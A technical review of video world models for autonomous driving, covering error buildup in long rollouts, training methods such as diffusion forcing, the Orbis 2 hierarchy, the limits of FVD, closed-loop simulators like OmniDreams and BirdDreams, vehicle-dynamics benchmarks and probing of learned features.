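Suppose each new frame multiplies the existing error by g and adds one unit of new error. If g is 0.9, the error levels off at 10. If g is 1.1, it exceeds 1,100 after 50 frames, or ten seconds. Stability therefore depends on whether the model tends to correct errors in its input or amplify them. Teacher forcing does nothing to bring g below 1, because the training inputs contain no errors to correct.

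Turns are especially difficult because the model has to generate buildings and side streets that weren't in the earlier frames. In one example by Mousakhan and colleagues, Vista's frames become blurred during a turn and the ego vehicle stops within ten seconds. They attribute this to the model's inability to recover from its own poor frames.

One way to keep long predictions stable is to corrupt the model's context during training. Orbis adds noise to some of its context frames. DrivingWorld replaces random tokens in half its training sequences, and its FVD over 40 frames was 159 with this change and 325 without it. RAYNOVA inserts random errors and trains on long sequences frame by frame, which lowered its FVD from 100 to 91.

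Random damage doesn't look much like a model's real mistakes, though. When a predicted lane gradually straightens, every frame is wrong in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore put Epona's own predictions into the history. At every tenth training step, the model predicts three frames in a row, each from a history that includes the earlier predictions. Generating these frames in full would take too long, so the model estimates each one in a single step. Epona generated two-minute videos with this training, whereas without it the pictures deteriorated after 10 to 20 seconds.

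Using a model's own predictions creates another difficulty. If the model predicts that a van gives way and in the recording it drives on, the next recorded frame is no longer a sensible target. FAR-Drive reduces this mismatch by mixing the generated frame x̂ with the true one:

x̃ = α · x̂ + (1 − α) · x.

The share of generated content, α, rises from zero to about 0.7 by the end of the reported training. FAR-Drive also receives the boxes and map for each coming frame, so it rarely has to predict what the van will do. A label-free model doesn't receive these inputs. Self Forcing avoids the problem differently. The model continues from its own frames, and training compares the resulting videos with a target distribution rather than with one particular recording.

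### Diffusion forcing

Diffusion forcing changes the training task itself. The software gives every frame in a clip its own random amount of noise, and the network has to denoise all of them:

L = E Σᵢ ‖vᵢ(x₀^{τ₀}, …, x_N^{τ_N}) − (εᵢ − xᵢ)‖²,

where τᵢ is the noise level of frame i. In teacher forcing, every frame except the last has a noise level of zero and only the last counts towards the loss.

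Varying the noise level of each frame trains the network on different tasks from the same clip. If the first four frames are nearly clean and the fifth is pure noise, the network has to predict the next frame. If only the middle frame is noisy, it has to fill a gap. If every frame is half noisy, it has to combine partial information from the whole clip. The network therefore learns to work from a history that is partly unreliable. But because the noise is random, diffusion forcing doesn't expose the model to its own systematic mistakes either.

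### What FVD measures

To calculate FVD, the software passes real and generated videos through a network that other researchers trained to recognize human actions. It then compares the averages, μ, and the spreads, Σ, of the resulting features:

FVD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½),

where r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula is just the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real videos have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated ones 5 and 3, the FVD is 3² + 2² = 13.

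Mousakhan and colleagues warn that FVD is not very sensitive to a car's movement, because its features come from videos of people's actions. A vehicle that slides sideways may hardly affect the score. Like FID, FVD can't show whether a particular car went the right way, because it compares whole sets of videos.

Scores depend on the frame rate too. An earlier Cosmos model from NVIDIA scored 211 on the nuPlan dataset at ten frames a second and 292 when Mousakhan and colleagues dropped every other frame. Different teams can also get different scores for the same model. Zhang and colleagues list Vista's FVD on nuScenes as 89.4, while Wang and colleagues measured 128.5 when they ran the released version. That difference is much larger than Epona's lead over Vista, 82.8 against 89.4.

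To measure movement more directly, Mousakhan and colleagues used another network to estimate the car's path from each video. They counted a generated path as realistic if it lay close enough to some real path, with a stricter limit where real paths are similar to one another. On ten-second turns, 47% of Orbis's paths passed when differences in speed were ignored, compared with 39% for Vista and 33% for GEM, another driving model adapted from a general video generator. When speed counted too, the figures were 41%, 25% and 27%. Orbis did best on both measures but still failed on more than half of the turns, which a low FVD could easily hide.

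An FVD score for a short rollout also gives little information about decay, because the first generated frames closely resemble the real ones before them. Mittal and colleagues calculate FVD separately for consecutive four-second windows and define

FVD-slope = (FVD_T − FVD₁) / (T − 1),

where T is the number of windows. With four windows, a slope of 100 means that the last window scores 300 points worse than the first. The slope ignores the windows in between, and a model that is equally bad throughout has a slope of zero, so it's only useful alongside the FVD itself.

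### Orbis 2: a coarse forecast and a detailed one

Orbis 2, which Mittal and colleagues published in July 2026, has two predictors with about half a billion parameters each. An abstract predictor forecasts compressed DINO features, which contain little texture, at two frames a second, and a detailed predictor fills in the images at ten frames a second.

A rollout repeats the same cycle every half second:

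1. The abstract predictor takes five frames, which span the last two seconds, and predicts the scene half a second ahead.
2. The detailed predictor takes this forecast and its own last five frames, and generates the next five frames together.
3. Both predictors move forward by half a second and use their own output as context.

If the car is turning past a parked van, the abstract predictor predicts roughly where the van will be in half a second, and the detailed one fills in how it gets there. Steering commands, which Mittal and colleagues tested separately, enter only through the abstract predictor. Both predictors are autoregressive, the abstract one frame by frame and the detailed one chunk by chunk.

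The abstract predictor feeds its output back only twice a second instead of ten times, and it can't accumulate errors in textures that its latents don't contain. But some of the gap between training and use remains, because the detailed predictor learns with true abstract latents and relies on predicted ones during a rollout.

### What the hierarchy contributes

Mittal and colleagues compared several arrangements, using smaller models and images of 336 by 192 pixels. The scores are for 16-second rollouts on drives with turns.

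| Arrangement | FVD | FVD-slope |
|---|---|---|
| One predictor, detailed latents, 10 frames a second | 170.02 | 101.63 |
| One predictor, abstract latents, 10 frames a second | 490.04 | 48.38 |
| One predictor, both kinds of latent combined | 184.69 | 96.55 |
| Abstract at 2 frames a second, then detailed at 10 | 209.15 | 47.87 |
| Detailed at 2, then detailed at 10 | 207.71 | 81.40 |
| Abstract at 10, then detailed at 10 | 551.38 | 137.07 |

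The arrangement chosen for Orbis 2, in the fourth row, decays least, but the single detailed predictor has a better FVD over the full 16 seconds. The hierarchy is worthwhile mainly for longer rollouts, where its slower decay has more time to make a difference.

The abstract predictor's abstract latents and low frame rate both matter. When it used detailed latents, its forecasts drifted, and so did the detailed predictor's. When it ran at ten frames a second, the car gradually came to a stop. Mittal and colleagues explain that the abstract latents are too coarse to register the small movements between frames a tenth of a second apart. Latent size also made a difference. In 32-second rollouts of the abstract predictor, the slope was 50.7 with 16 numbers per patch, 66.5 with eight and 62.5 with 32.

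The training method had an even larger effect. When both predictors learned only by teacher forcing, the hierarchy had a slope of 107.21, no better than the single detailed predictor. Training the abstract predictor first with diffusion forcing and then briefly with teacher forcing cut the slope to 47.87 and the FVD from 239.46 to 209.15. The two versions were the same size and used the same data and computation.

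Mittal and colleagues find that teacher forcing gives steadier rollouts and diffusion forcing gives richer internal features, so they use both. Their comparison doesn't include a version trained with diffusion forcing alone, so it doesn't show how much the final phase adds to stability. They haven't established why diffusion forcing helps, but they suspect that the noise acts like extra variety in the data, and that learning to fill gaps and remove noise also helps the network predict.

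### Orbis 2 against other models

The full-size model has 1.07 billion parameters. The first three columns show FVD over six seconds, and the last shows how fast quality falls over 16 seconds.

| Model | nuPlan | Waymo | nuPlan turns | FVD-slope, turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 289.95 | 351.42 | 353.27 | 434.67 |
| GEM | 348.36 | 218.61 | 318.73 | 258.00 |
| Orbis | 132.25 | 180.54 | 239.05 | 99.67 |
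| Epona | 251.81 | 373.03 | 123.60 | 93.89 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 67.74 | 116.12 | 126.26 | 189.34 |
| Orbis 2 | 98.97 | 98.01 | 187.53 | 46.45 |

Orbis 2 is the most stable. Its last window scores about 140 points worse than its first, while the gap is about 570 points for Cosmos and 1,300 for Vista. However, Epona and Cosmos do better than Orbis 2 in the first six seconds of a turn. Epona had an advantage because it trained on nuPlan recordings. It came last on Waymo's data, which it hadn't seen. Cosmos is twice the size of Orbis 2 and trained on more than three times as much driving video, from sources that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed.

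The table also mixes frame rates. The Vista and GEM scores match those Mousakhan and colleagues obtained at ten frames a second, while the nuPlan and Waymo scores for Orbis were measured at five, which tends to give worse scores. The improvement from Orbis to Orbis 2 may therefore be somewhat smaller than it appears.

Orbis 2 generates 4.37 frames a second on an H100 chip, compared with 0.70 for Orbis, 0.44 for GEM and 0.4 for Epona. Part of the gain comes from generating frames in chunks. For five frames, Orbis 2 needs 15 passes through the abstract predictor and 30 through the detailed one, or nine passes per frame, while Orbis needs 30 per frame. The comparison with Epona is less even, because Epona's frames have more than three times as many pixels and its developers normally use 100 steps.

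Orbis 2's video runs at ten frames a second, so 4.37 frames a second is still less than half of real time. Mittal and colleagues then used consistency distillation to train a copy of the abstract predictor to go from noise to frame in far fewer steps, and gave the detailed predictor a more efficient stepping method. These changes raised the speed to 17.40 frames a second, faster than real time, with a slight loss of quality.

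### What leaves the context

A model can keep generating sharp frames while losing information about what earlier frames showed. Orbis uses one second of history as context and Epona uses two, and even Orbis 2's abstract predictor uses only about two seconds. If a pedestrian walks behind a van and stays hidden for three seconds, the last frame that showed the pedestrian has left the context. Unless later frames contain some trace of the pedestrian, the model can bring the pedestrian back only by chance.

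A longer context helps but needs more memory. Increasing Epona's history from two frames to ten lowered its FVD over 40 frames from 104 to 75, and ten was the most that Zhang and colleagues could fit in memory.

He and colleagues tested much longer periods by running six long-video methods, all based on the same general video generator, for ten minutes. In one video a clock tower vanished or turned into a different building, and in another a kiosk appeared in the middle of the road. FVD-slope might barely reflect such changes, because a street with the wrong building can look as realistic as a street with the right one.

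## Using predicted video as a driving simulator, and testing its responses

Engineers turn a world model into a simulator by connecting it to a policy. The policy chooses where the ego vehicle goes, and the world model generates the camera images. The video must be sharp and stable, and it must also change correctly when the policy does something the human driver in the recording didn't do.

### The loop, step by step

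Suppose a policy steers slightly too far to the left. In an open-loop test, the next recorded frame still shows the car in the middle of its lane, so the mistake has no consequences. In a closed-loop test, the next frame has to show the lane marking closer to the car, and the policy has to correct its course. A recording can't supply that frame. *HelloWorld* (2026), a report on a 2-billion-parameter driving world model, points out that driving logs contain only the trajectories and traffic that the cars encountered.

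Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, describe a complete loop. It starts from one real camera image and then repeats these steps:

1. The policy receives the latest frames and proposes a path.
2. AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulation software, moves the ego vehicle along that path and updates the other road users.
3. A renderer draws the new scene from the camera's position as a simple diagram, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles.
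4. The video model, OmniDreams, turns the diagram, a text prompt and its memory of earlier frames into realistic images, using two denoising steps.
5. The images go back to the policy.

In a simpler arrangement, used by Orbis 2, the action goes directly into the video model, which then has to predict the traffic as well as the images.

The four-camera version of OmniDreams generates video in chunks of 16 time steps, each chunk covering 533 milliseconds. The ego vehicle's path through a chunk has to be fixed before generation starts, so AlpaSim commits the vehicle to the policy's latest plan until the next chunk. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels 7.4 metres during a chunk. Basant and colleagues also considered letting the policy replan within a chunk without new images, but many research policies can't work with images that lag behind the car's position.

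Speed is no longer the main obstacle, at least on expensive hardware. The single-camera version generates 68 frames a second on one GB300 chip, more than twice the 30 frames a second of its training video.

*HelloWorld* distinguishes interactive video of this kind from a validated closed loop, which also needs realistic vehicle dynamics, traffic that reacts, and measurements taken while a policy is driving. If there are several cameras, their views must also agree.

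### What recordings teach about steering

Human drivers nearly always respond to the scene in predictable ways, such as turning left where the road bends left and braking when the car in front brakes. A model can therefore predict much of what happens from the scene alone, without learning much about what the steering command does. A simulator is most useful for testing mistakes, such as swerving across a clear road or braking hard for no reason. Recordings contain very few of these, so the model has to extrapolate.

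The context frames also cause a problem when testing a model on recorded paths. If the last two seconds of video show the car turning at 15 degrees a second, continuing that turn gives a good guess at the next second. Mittal and colleagues warn that a model that can't steer at all could still score well on such a test.

The GAIA-1 team used individual clips to illustrate the model's response to unusual steering. In some, the ego vehicle leaves its lane. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, praised the model's "precise control" and the way other road users react to the car. Selected clips show that the model can generate such driving, but not how far the car strays from the commanded path or how often the model fails.

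### Five commands for the same turn

To measure this, Mittal and colleagues gave three models commands that the models couldn't infer from the context frames. They took six-second drives with turns from nuPlan and altered the recorded motion in four ways, multiplying either the speed or the turning rate by 0.5 or 1.5. A separate vision model, VGGT, then estimated the ego vehicle's path from each generated video. The table gives the average distance in metres between the estimated and commanded positions.

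| Command | Orbis | Epona | Orbis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded path | 2.30 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Half the speed | 1.39 | 1.76 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times the speed | 3.27 | 2.10 | 1.70 |
| Half the turning rate | 1.31 | 1.81 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 times the turning rate | 3.69 | 2.42 | 2.38 |

Orbis 2 has the lowest error in every row. Its most striking result, 0.22 metres at half speed, is weaker evidence than it looks, because VGGT recovers the shape of a path but not its absolute size. The team therefore multiplied each estimated path by the number that fits it best to the commanded one,

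s = Σₜ xₜ · yₜ / Σₜ xₜ · xₜ,

where x stands for the estimated positions and y for the commanded ones. Halving the speed without changing the turning rate produces a half-size copy of the original path. Suppose a model disregards the command and drives the recorded path perfectly at full speed. Then x = 2y, s is 0.5, and the error after rescaling is zero. The half-speed test thus shows that the path had the right shape, but it can't show that the car slowed down.

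If a model drove exactly as it did for the recorded path, its error would be 0.5 times its first-row error at half speed and 1.5 times at the higher speed. For Epona, these errors would be 0.70 and 2.10 metres. Its actual error at half speed was 1.76 metres, so the command changed the path but made its shape worse. At the higher speed, its error was exactly 2.10 metres, which may be a coincidence.

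The turning-rate tests are more informative. If a car is turning through 90 degrees in six seconds at 18 kilometres an hour, a model that completes the full turn despite a command to halve the turning rate has an average error of about 3.8 metres, and rescaling doesn't reduce it. The error would be smaller for gentler turns. Orbis 2's error of 0.59 metres is well below those of the other two models and suggests that it responds to steering. But its lead over Epona shrinks to four centimetres when the command is to turn more sharply, which brings more unseen street into view.

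### Braking on a wet road

A car can follow the commanded path and still move in a way that no real car could. Tyres provide only a limited amount of grip, which restricts braking and cornering together:

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μ · g.

Here a_x and a_y are the accelerations along and across the car, g is gravitational acceleration, and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. The shortest stopping distance from speed v is v² / (2μg). At 50 kilometres an hour, this is about 12 metres when μ is 0.8 and 33 metres when μ is 0.3. A generated video in which the car stops after 12 metres on a slippery road may look normal, but a policy trained on it could learn to brake too late.

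*VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such errors. It connects CARLA, which renders the images, to CarSim, which calculates tyre forces, suspension and weight transfer 2,000 times a second. The benchmark includes all 10,080 combinations of five vehicles, four levels of friction, three manoeuvres, four speeds, 14 scenes and three sun angles, so the team can change one factor, such as friction, and compare the change in a model's output with the change that CarSim calculated.

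The camera sits outside the car and moves rigidly with it, so software can estimate pitch and roll as well as position from the video. The score has three equally weighted parts: position, motion (speed and tilt), and dynamics. The dynamics part measures how often the acceleration stays within the limit of tire grip. This part also compares videos made under different conditions to check whether the motion changes in the right direction, by the right amount and with the right overall trend.

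The table shows six of the 12 models. The visual rank combines two existing benchmarks of video quality.

| Model | VehDyn rank | Visual rank | Frames within the limit of grip | Trend score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivingWorld | 1 | 9 | 0.685 | 0.817 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 2 | 4 | 0.591 | 0.746 |
| LTX-Video 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.686 | 0.539 |
| GEM | 4 | 11 | 0.549 | 0.769 |
| Vista | 8 | 12 | 0.533 | 0.706 |
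| Epona | 11 | 10 | 0.394 | 0.844 |
| Original simulator video | – | – | 0.900 | 0.803 |

DrivingWorld produces the most realistic car motion but ranks ninth for visual quality. Across all 12 models, Wang and colleagues find only a weak relation between visual quality and dynamics. Ten models score within 20% of the original video for position. For dynamics, DrivingWorld reaches 91.6% of the original's score, while ten of the others reach less than 81%. Epona follows the trend best, yet its acceleration exceeds the limit of grip in most frames. Its cars may brake for longer on a slippery road, as they should, but still brake harder than the tyres would allow.

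The original video doesn't get perfect scores because the team also estimates its motion from the images. Two models get a higher trend score than the original, so small differences in that column mean little.

The comparison between models isn't quite even either, because the general video models received only an image and a caption, while the driving models also received the vehicle's trajectory or poses, which presumably already reflect the longer braking distance on a slippery road. All but one of the models had also trained on VehDyn's simulated videos, so the results don't show how much physics they had learned from real driving.

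In a loop like NVIDIA's, AlpaSim's physics module calculates where a braking car stops, and the video model only has to show it there. If the action goes directly into the video model instead, nothing else in the loop will correct a car that stops too soon.

### Traffic that reacts

Other road users are harder to simulate than the ego vehicle because they react to what it does. Suppose a policy brakes earlier than the human driver did. If the simulator replays the recorded traffic, the car behind may hit the ego vehicle, although a real driver would have slowed down. Some simulators use a separate traffic model to avoid this. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo et al., 2026) reports that Wayve's GAIA-4 starts from recorded scenes and can let chosen road users react while everything else follows the recording.

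BirdDreams learns the reactions as part of the video. This is difficult from camera images alone because cars hide one another and the same movement looks smaller at a distance. With the 60-degree camera from the tokenizer example, a car that moves one metre sideways shifts by 44 pixels at ten metres, but by only nine at 50 metres. BirdDreams therefore learns to generate two videos at once, one from the camera's position and one from above. The view from above is a simple drawing in which a metre is the same length everywhere. Vehicles appear as blocks with a red front and a blue rear to show which way they face.

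Two linked transformers generate the camera video and the drawing, and each uses information from the other at every layer. The drawing helps with positions and movement, while the camera video contains things the drawing leaves out, such as the state of a traffic light. During training, each video gets its own random amount of noise, so the model also learns to reconstruct either one from a cleaner version of the other.

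The drawing also makes the ego vehicle easier to steer. It covers about 69 metres across 480 pixels, so if the command moves the car five metres forward, the software shifts the latest drawing by about 35 pixels. The shifted drawing shows what the scene would look like if everyone else stood still, and the model uses it as a guide when predicting how the others move. On NVIDIA's test clips, BirdDreams strayed from recorded ego paths by 3.83 metres on average, compared with 5.88 for a related model that generates only the camera video. Both figures come from recorded paths, but BirdDreams starts from a single image, which contains less information about the coming motion than a series of frames would.

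To test how other vehicles react, Seo and colleagues changed the ego vehicle's path and asked 25 people to compare pairs of videos, one from BirdDreams and one from the camera-only model. Both models received the same road map and starting image, but no information about how the other vehicles would move. Across 375 comparisons, participants judged the traffic more realistic in BirdDreams 57% of the time and in the camera-only model 24% of the time, and saw no difference in the rest.

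Participants could also mark what was wrong with the video they rejected. They marked a missing reaction, such as a driver who doesn't brake when another car cuts in, in 19% of all comparisons for the camera-only model and 11% for BirdDreams. But they rejected the camera-only model's videos far more often, and among each model's rejected videos, the share with a missing reaction was about 33% for the camera-only model and 46% for BirdDreams. Impossible movements, such as sliding or vanishing cars, were marked in about 47% of the camera-only model's rejected videos and 38% of BirdDreams', and unnatural driving in 42% and 25%. The study is good evidence that traffic moves more believably in BirdDreams' videos, but weaker evidence that BirdDreams has solved the problem of missing reactions.

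Realistic reactions also have to occur at realistic rates. Given the same starting image and ego path, BirdDreams produced a collision with one random seed but not with another. That variety is useful because real drivers differ too. But viewers who judge one video at a time can't tell whether simulated drivers give way more often than real ones.

### Boxes and maps as controls

Most of these simulators still use labelled boxes and maps because they let engineers specify a scene. An engineer who wants a cyclist to emerge from behind a bus can place the cyclist directly if the model takes boxes as input. With a purely self-supervised model, the engineer has to generate many continuations and hope that one contains the event.

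GAIA-2 accepts the weather, time of day and country as inputs, as well as boxes and road descriptions (Wayve, *GAIA 2 Technical Report*, 2025). *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds control over appearance. For each object, it combines the eight corners of a 3D box, a class name, a picture and a written description into one control token. It also takes maps and the ego vehicle's positions as tokens.

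Generated video can help train detectors to find rare objects. Cheng and colleagues adapted M4World to lorries carrying trees and added 500 generated clips to the 50,000 real ones used to train a detector. The detector then found 69.7% of such lorries, up from 1.0%, while its average precision on ordinary scenes stayed almost the same. Labelling the lorries in generated clips takes little extra work, because the boxes that control the video can also serve as its labels.

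BoschDreams-7V, the video model in *Controllable Surround-View Video World Model for Long-Horizon Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), relies on annotations for the entire layout. An outside simulator controls all the traffic and projects map lines and 3D boxes into seven camera views. The video model then adds surfaces, light and weather. Because all seven projections come from one 3D scene, a van that leaves the front camera's view enters the side camera's view in the right place. The projections don't determine the van's colour or whether its door is dented, so the model also exchanges information between neighbouring cameras. It does this for only 14 of the 42 possible directed pairs of cameras, because the rest have little or no view in common.

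Giving a video model boxes doesn't guarantee that its output will match what was requested. In its fast setting, BoschDreams-7V generates 10.85 frames a second for each camera, and the ego vehicle's path in the video differs from the intended one by 7.02 metres on average. A slower setting with more pixels and denoising steps reduces this to 4.90 metres. Some of the error may come from estimating the path rather than from the video itself. Basant and colleagues check the other vehicles by running BEVFormer, a detector trained on annotations, on OmniDreams's output and comparing its detections with the requested boxes.

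The controls can also conflict with the image. When Basant and colleagues edited an unusual object into the first frame of an OmniDreams video, the diagram had no box for it, and the object's appearance and motion were often wrong in later frames. They then trained another version of the model with some of the moving objects' boxes removed at random, so that it learned to keep an object in the scene even when it had no box.

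The table shows how annotations enter each model's training.

| Model | Annotations | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Orbis 2 | No boxes, classes or maps | – |
| GAIA-2 | Boxes and road descriptions | Input |
| M4World | Boxes, classes, object descriptions and maps | Input |
| BoschDreams-7V | Boxes and maps, drawn into each camera view | Input |
| OmniDreams | Boxes and maps, drawn into each camera view | Input |
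| BirdDreams | Boxes and maps, drawn from above | Second video to predict |

Only Orbis 2 is label-free in the sense used here. BirdDreams can run from one image without a map or boxes, but it learned from annotated scenes. People didn't necessarily draw these annotations by hand. For OmniDreams, a detector and tracker produced the boxes, which may have the blind spots of automatic labels, and a ready-made city map supplied the lanes.

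### How companies use them

NVIDIA has released the code and weights of OmniDreams. Its announcement, *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026), followed on 5 November 2026. NVIDIA also uses OmniDreams to repair images from NuRec, its older simulator, which reconstructs recorded streets in 3D. These reconstructions blur or tear when the ego vehicle leaves the original path. The repair version starts denoising from the damaged image instead of pure noise, so it keeps the layout of the real street.

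Waymo reports that its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and that its software has driven billions more in simulation. One of its example simulations begins as a replay of a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, and the world model takes over when the simulation departs from the recording.

Wayve uses GAIA-3 to test its driving software in dangerous "what-if" situations and under changed visual conditions. EVMagz reports that the model has 15 billion parameters and that Wayve trained it on about ten times as much data as GAIA-2. Bosch connects BoschDreams-7V to an AI agent that turns fault reports from its fleet into edited test scenes. According to a comparison by Jiang and colleagues, Xiaomi's second world model accepts boxes, road layouts and text, and can generate up to seven camera views for several minutes, and the company has also used it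 for reinforcement learning.

### Do simulated scores predict driving on the road?

Basant and colleagues come closest to testing this. They ran four policies for 20 seconds in each of 501 scenes, using both NuRec and OmniDreams, with the same traffic, physics and starting conditions. The policies ranked in the same order in both simulators when collisions and departures from the road were counted together. The team calls this "direct evidence" that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world.

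That goes too far. Two simulators that ranked four policies at random would agree only once in 24 times, but this order was largely predictable. Three of the policies were the same model, Alpamayo 1.5, with four, two and one cameras, and it should drive worse with fewer. NVIDIA had built the fourth policy, which performed best, from OmniDreams itself.

The test also counted incidents only while the ego vehicle was within four metres of the recorded path. This limit is sensible for a comparison with NuRec, whose images are reliable there, but generated video is most useful further away. In a separate test, the team replayed the same trajectories in both simulators. NuRec's images got worse as the car moved further from the recorded path, while OmniDreams's quality declined much less. The team measured quality with FVD, so the result shows that OmniDreams's images still looked like real driving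 video, but not that the policy would have met the same situations on a real road.

The comparison was between two simulators, and Basant and colleagues give no road results for the four policies. comma.ai has deployed a policy trained in a learned simulator, which shows that such training can work on real roads, but not that a higher simulated score means better driving. A stronger test would be to run several versions of a driving system with known and different incident rates on the road in generated video, and check whether their simulated rates differ in the same way. Companies with large fleets presumably have the road data to do this.

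## What the trained model knows about objects, distance and motion

To predict the next second of video well when the car in front starts to brake, a model has to separate the patches that show the car from those that show the road and estimate how fast the gap is closing. A network that represents the car as one moving object will predict its patches better than one that doesn't, so training on prediction alone should teach a good deal of perception.

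How much it should teach about distance is less clear. If a car W metres wide is Z metres away, its image is w = f · W / Z pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. When the gap closes at v metres a second, the width of the image grows at a rate of

dw/dt = w · v / Z.

A car 20 metres away and approaching at 5 metres a second initially grows in the image by 25% a second. So does a toy car a tenth of the size that is 2 metres away and approaching at half a metre a second. The growth rate depends only on v / Z, the approach speed divided by the distance, so a network could predict it perfectly without representing the distance in metres. The network may still learn the scale from familiar sizes, such as the width of a lane, but the training objective doesn't require this.

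The loss also gives every patch the same weight, regardless of how much its contents matter for safety. With the camera from the tokenizer example, a child 1.2 metres tall and 50 metres away is 11 pixels tall, less than one patch. If a model learns enough about children to raise the probability of the right code for that patch from 0.01 to 0.5, the total penalty for the frame falls by ln 50, or 3.9. If the model instead learns to predict 150 patches of foliage slightly better, multiplying each probability by 1.05, the penalty falls by 7.3. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for losses on pixels, which penalise every deviation equally, so the network uses capacity on textures, lighting and backgrounds.

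Both arguments can be right. A car ten metres ahead covers about 20 patches, so it affects the loss and also matters to the driver. Together, the arguments suggest that a video model should learn a lot about large, common things and much less about small or rare ones.

### Reading a frozen network

Researchers test this by probing. They freeze the trained network, run labelled images through it, and fit a small readout that predicts the labels from the network's internal features. The simplest readout is a linear probe. For a patch with features h, it calculates one score per class,

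s = W · h + b,

and picks the class with the highest score. With 19 classes and 768 numbers per patch, W and b contain only 19 × 769 = 14,611 adjustable numbers. Such a small readout can't learn much by itself, so a good result suggests that the features already separated the classes.

VaViM and Orbis 2 were both tested this way on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which people labelled the pixels by class. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). If a bus covers 1,000 pixels and the readout marks 900 pixels as bus, 700 of them correctly, the intersection is 700 and the union is 1,000 + 900 − 700 = 1,200, so the intersection over union is 700/1,200, or 58%. The mIoU averages this over all classes, so the train class counts as much as the road class.

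Measurements of what a trained model knows depend heavily on the probe used to read out its features. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, probed V-JEPA, a self-supervised model that learns to predict the features of hidden parts of a video instead of their pixels. Each probe had to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones in closely matched pairs. A pair counted only if both answers were right, so random guessing would score 25%. A linear probe scored 47.5%, a small neural network 87.7%, and an attentive probe, which processes the sequence of patches instead of their average, 95.0%. All three probes read the same frozen network, and the linear and attentive probes read the same layer. A low score from a weak probe therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks the information, and a high score from a powerful probe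 may partly reflect the probe's own computation.

Punzo and colleagues also warn that probing doesn't show whether a network uses the information it contains. Bartoccioni and colleagues list results that show how large the gap between having information and using it can be, although the results are for UniAD, the supervised driving system, not a video model. The tests used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that inserts hazards into recorded scenes. UniAD's planner hit a stationary obstacle in 87.8% of runs without its final optimization step and in 34.8% with it. A simple rule used UniAD's own detections and braked for anything within two metres to either side of the car's line of travel and less than two seconds ahead. It crashed in only 9.6% of runs. UniAD had evidently detected most of the obstacles, but its planner made poor use of them.

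To find out whether a network depends on an input, researchers have to change that input. *Does the Action Matter?* (Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo, 2026) did this with small networks that predict how a labelled street scene will look half a second later. Giving the networks the car's upcoming movement raised their Cityscapes score by at most 2.5 points, while giving them the movement from a different drive lowered it by up to 23.2 points. Two designs with almost the same accuracy, 59.5 and 59.1, lost 23.2 and 14.8 points respectively, so accuracy alone would not have shown how strongly each relied on the movement input.

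### VaViM: better video, worse features

Bartoccioni and colleagues used Humming-bird instead of a linear probe. This method stores features of labelled patches and gives each new patch the labels of the stored patches most similar to it. They call the test "zero-shot" because VaViM never trained on Cityscapes or KITTI, but the labels in the stored examples still come from people.

| Model | Cityscapes | KITTI, one frame | KITTI, eight frames |
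|---|---|---|---|
| VaViM, 185 million parameters | 20.0 | 25.5 | 22.1 |
| VaViM, 318 million | 21.2 | 25.1 | 23.3 |
| VaViM, 1.2 billion | 17.9 | 21.0 | 20.4 |
| DINO, 85 million | 31.5 | 34.7 | 35.1 |
| DINOv2-B, 86 million | 43.4 | 41.8 | 41.6 |
| DINOv2-L, 300 million | 13.0 | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| DINOv2-G, 1.1 billion | 37.8 | 40.9 | 40.6 |

These are mIoU scores, and VaViM's were measured after pretraining on unlabelled video. On Cityscapes, its best version scores about half as high as DINOv2-B, an image model that was not trained to predict video. Further training on nuPlan and nuScenes changed VaViM's Cityscapes scores by at most half a point.

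The largest VaViM made the best video but scored lowest of the three on every test. Its extra capacity may have gone to details that help predict codes but don't separate classes. The choice of layer could also matter, since the features came from layer 12 of 24 in every model, and the most useful layer may differ between models.

A longer clip did not help either. All three models scored lower with eight frames of KITTI than with one, while DINO's scores hardly changed. If VaViM had combined several views of a car into a better description of it, the scores should have risen.

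DINOv2-L scores 30 points below the smaller DINOv2-B and 25 below the larger DINOv2-G, and the same gap appears on KITTI. DINOv2-L is unlikely to be that much worse than the other two, so something in the test, such as the choice of features or the method of comparing them, probably lowered its score. If the test can underrate one good model by 25 points or more, it may underrate VaViM too.

VaViM also has two disadvantages in this test. Its attention is causal, so a patch at the top of a single image can't use anything below it, while DINO uses the whole image for every patch. VaViM's features are also used to predict the next code rather than to describe the current patch. There is some sign that the features hold more information than the scores reflect. When Bartoccioni and colleagues reduced the layer 22 features to their three main components and displayed these as colours, pedestrians,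 cars and road markings each tended to have their own colour. They conclude that the features carry meaning but vary too much within a class to do well at segmentation.

### Six driving models on the same tests

Mittal and colleagues probed Orbis 2 and five other driving models with linear readouts. The depth test uses KITTI, where lidar gives the true distance of many pixels. The readout assigns a probability to each of 256 distance ranges between 0 and 80 metres, and its depth estimate is the probability-weighted average of those ranges. The test measures root mean square error (RMSE), which gives large mistakes extra weight.

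| Model | Segmentation, mIoU (higher is better) | Depth, RMSE in metres (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Epona | 35.81 | 5.720 |
| Vista | 39.76 | 4.884 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 43.20 | 6.384 |
| GEM | 45.81 | 4.373 |
| Orbis | 52.39 | 4.321 |
| Orbis 2 | 58.29 | 4.157 |

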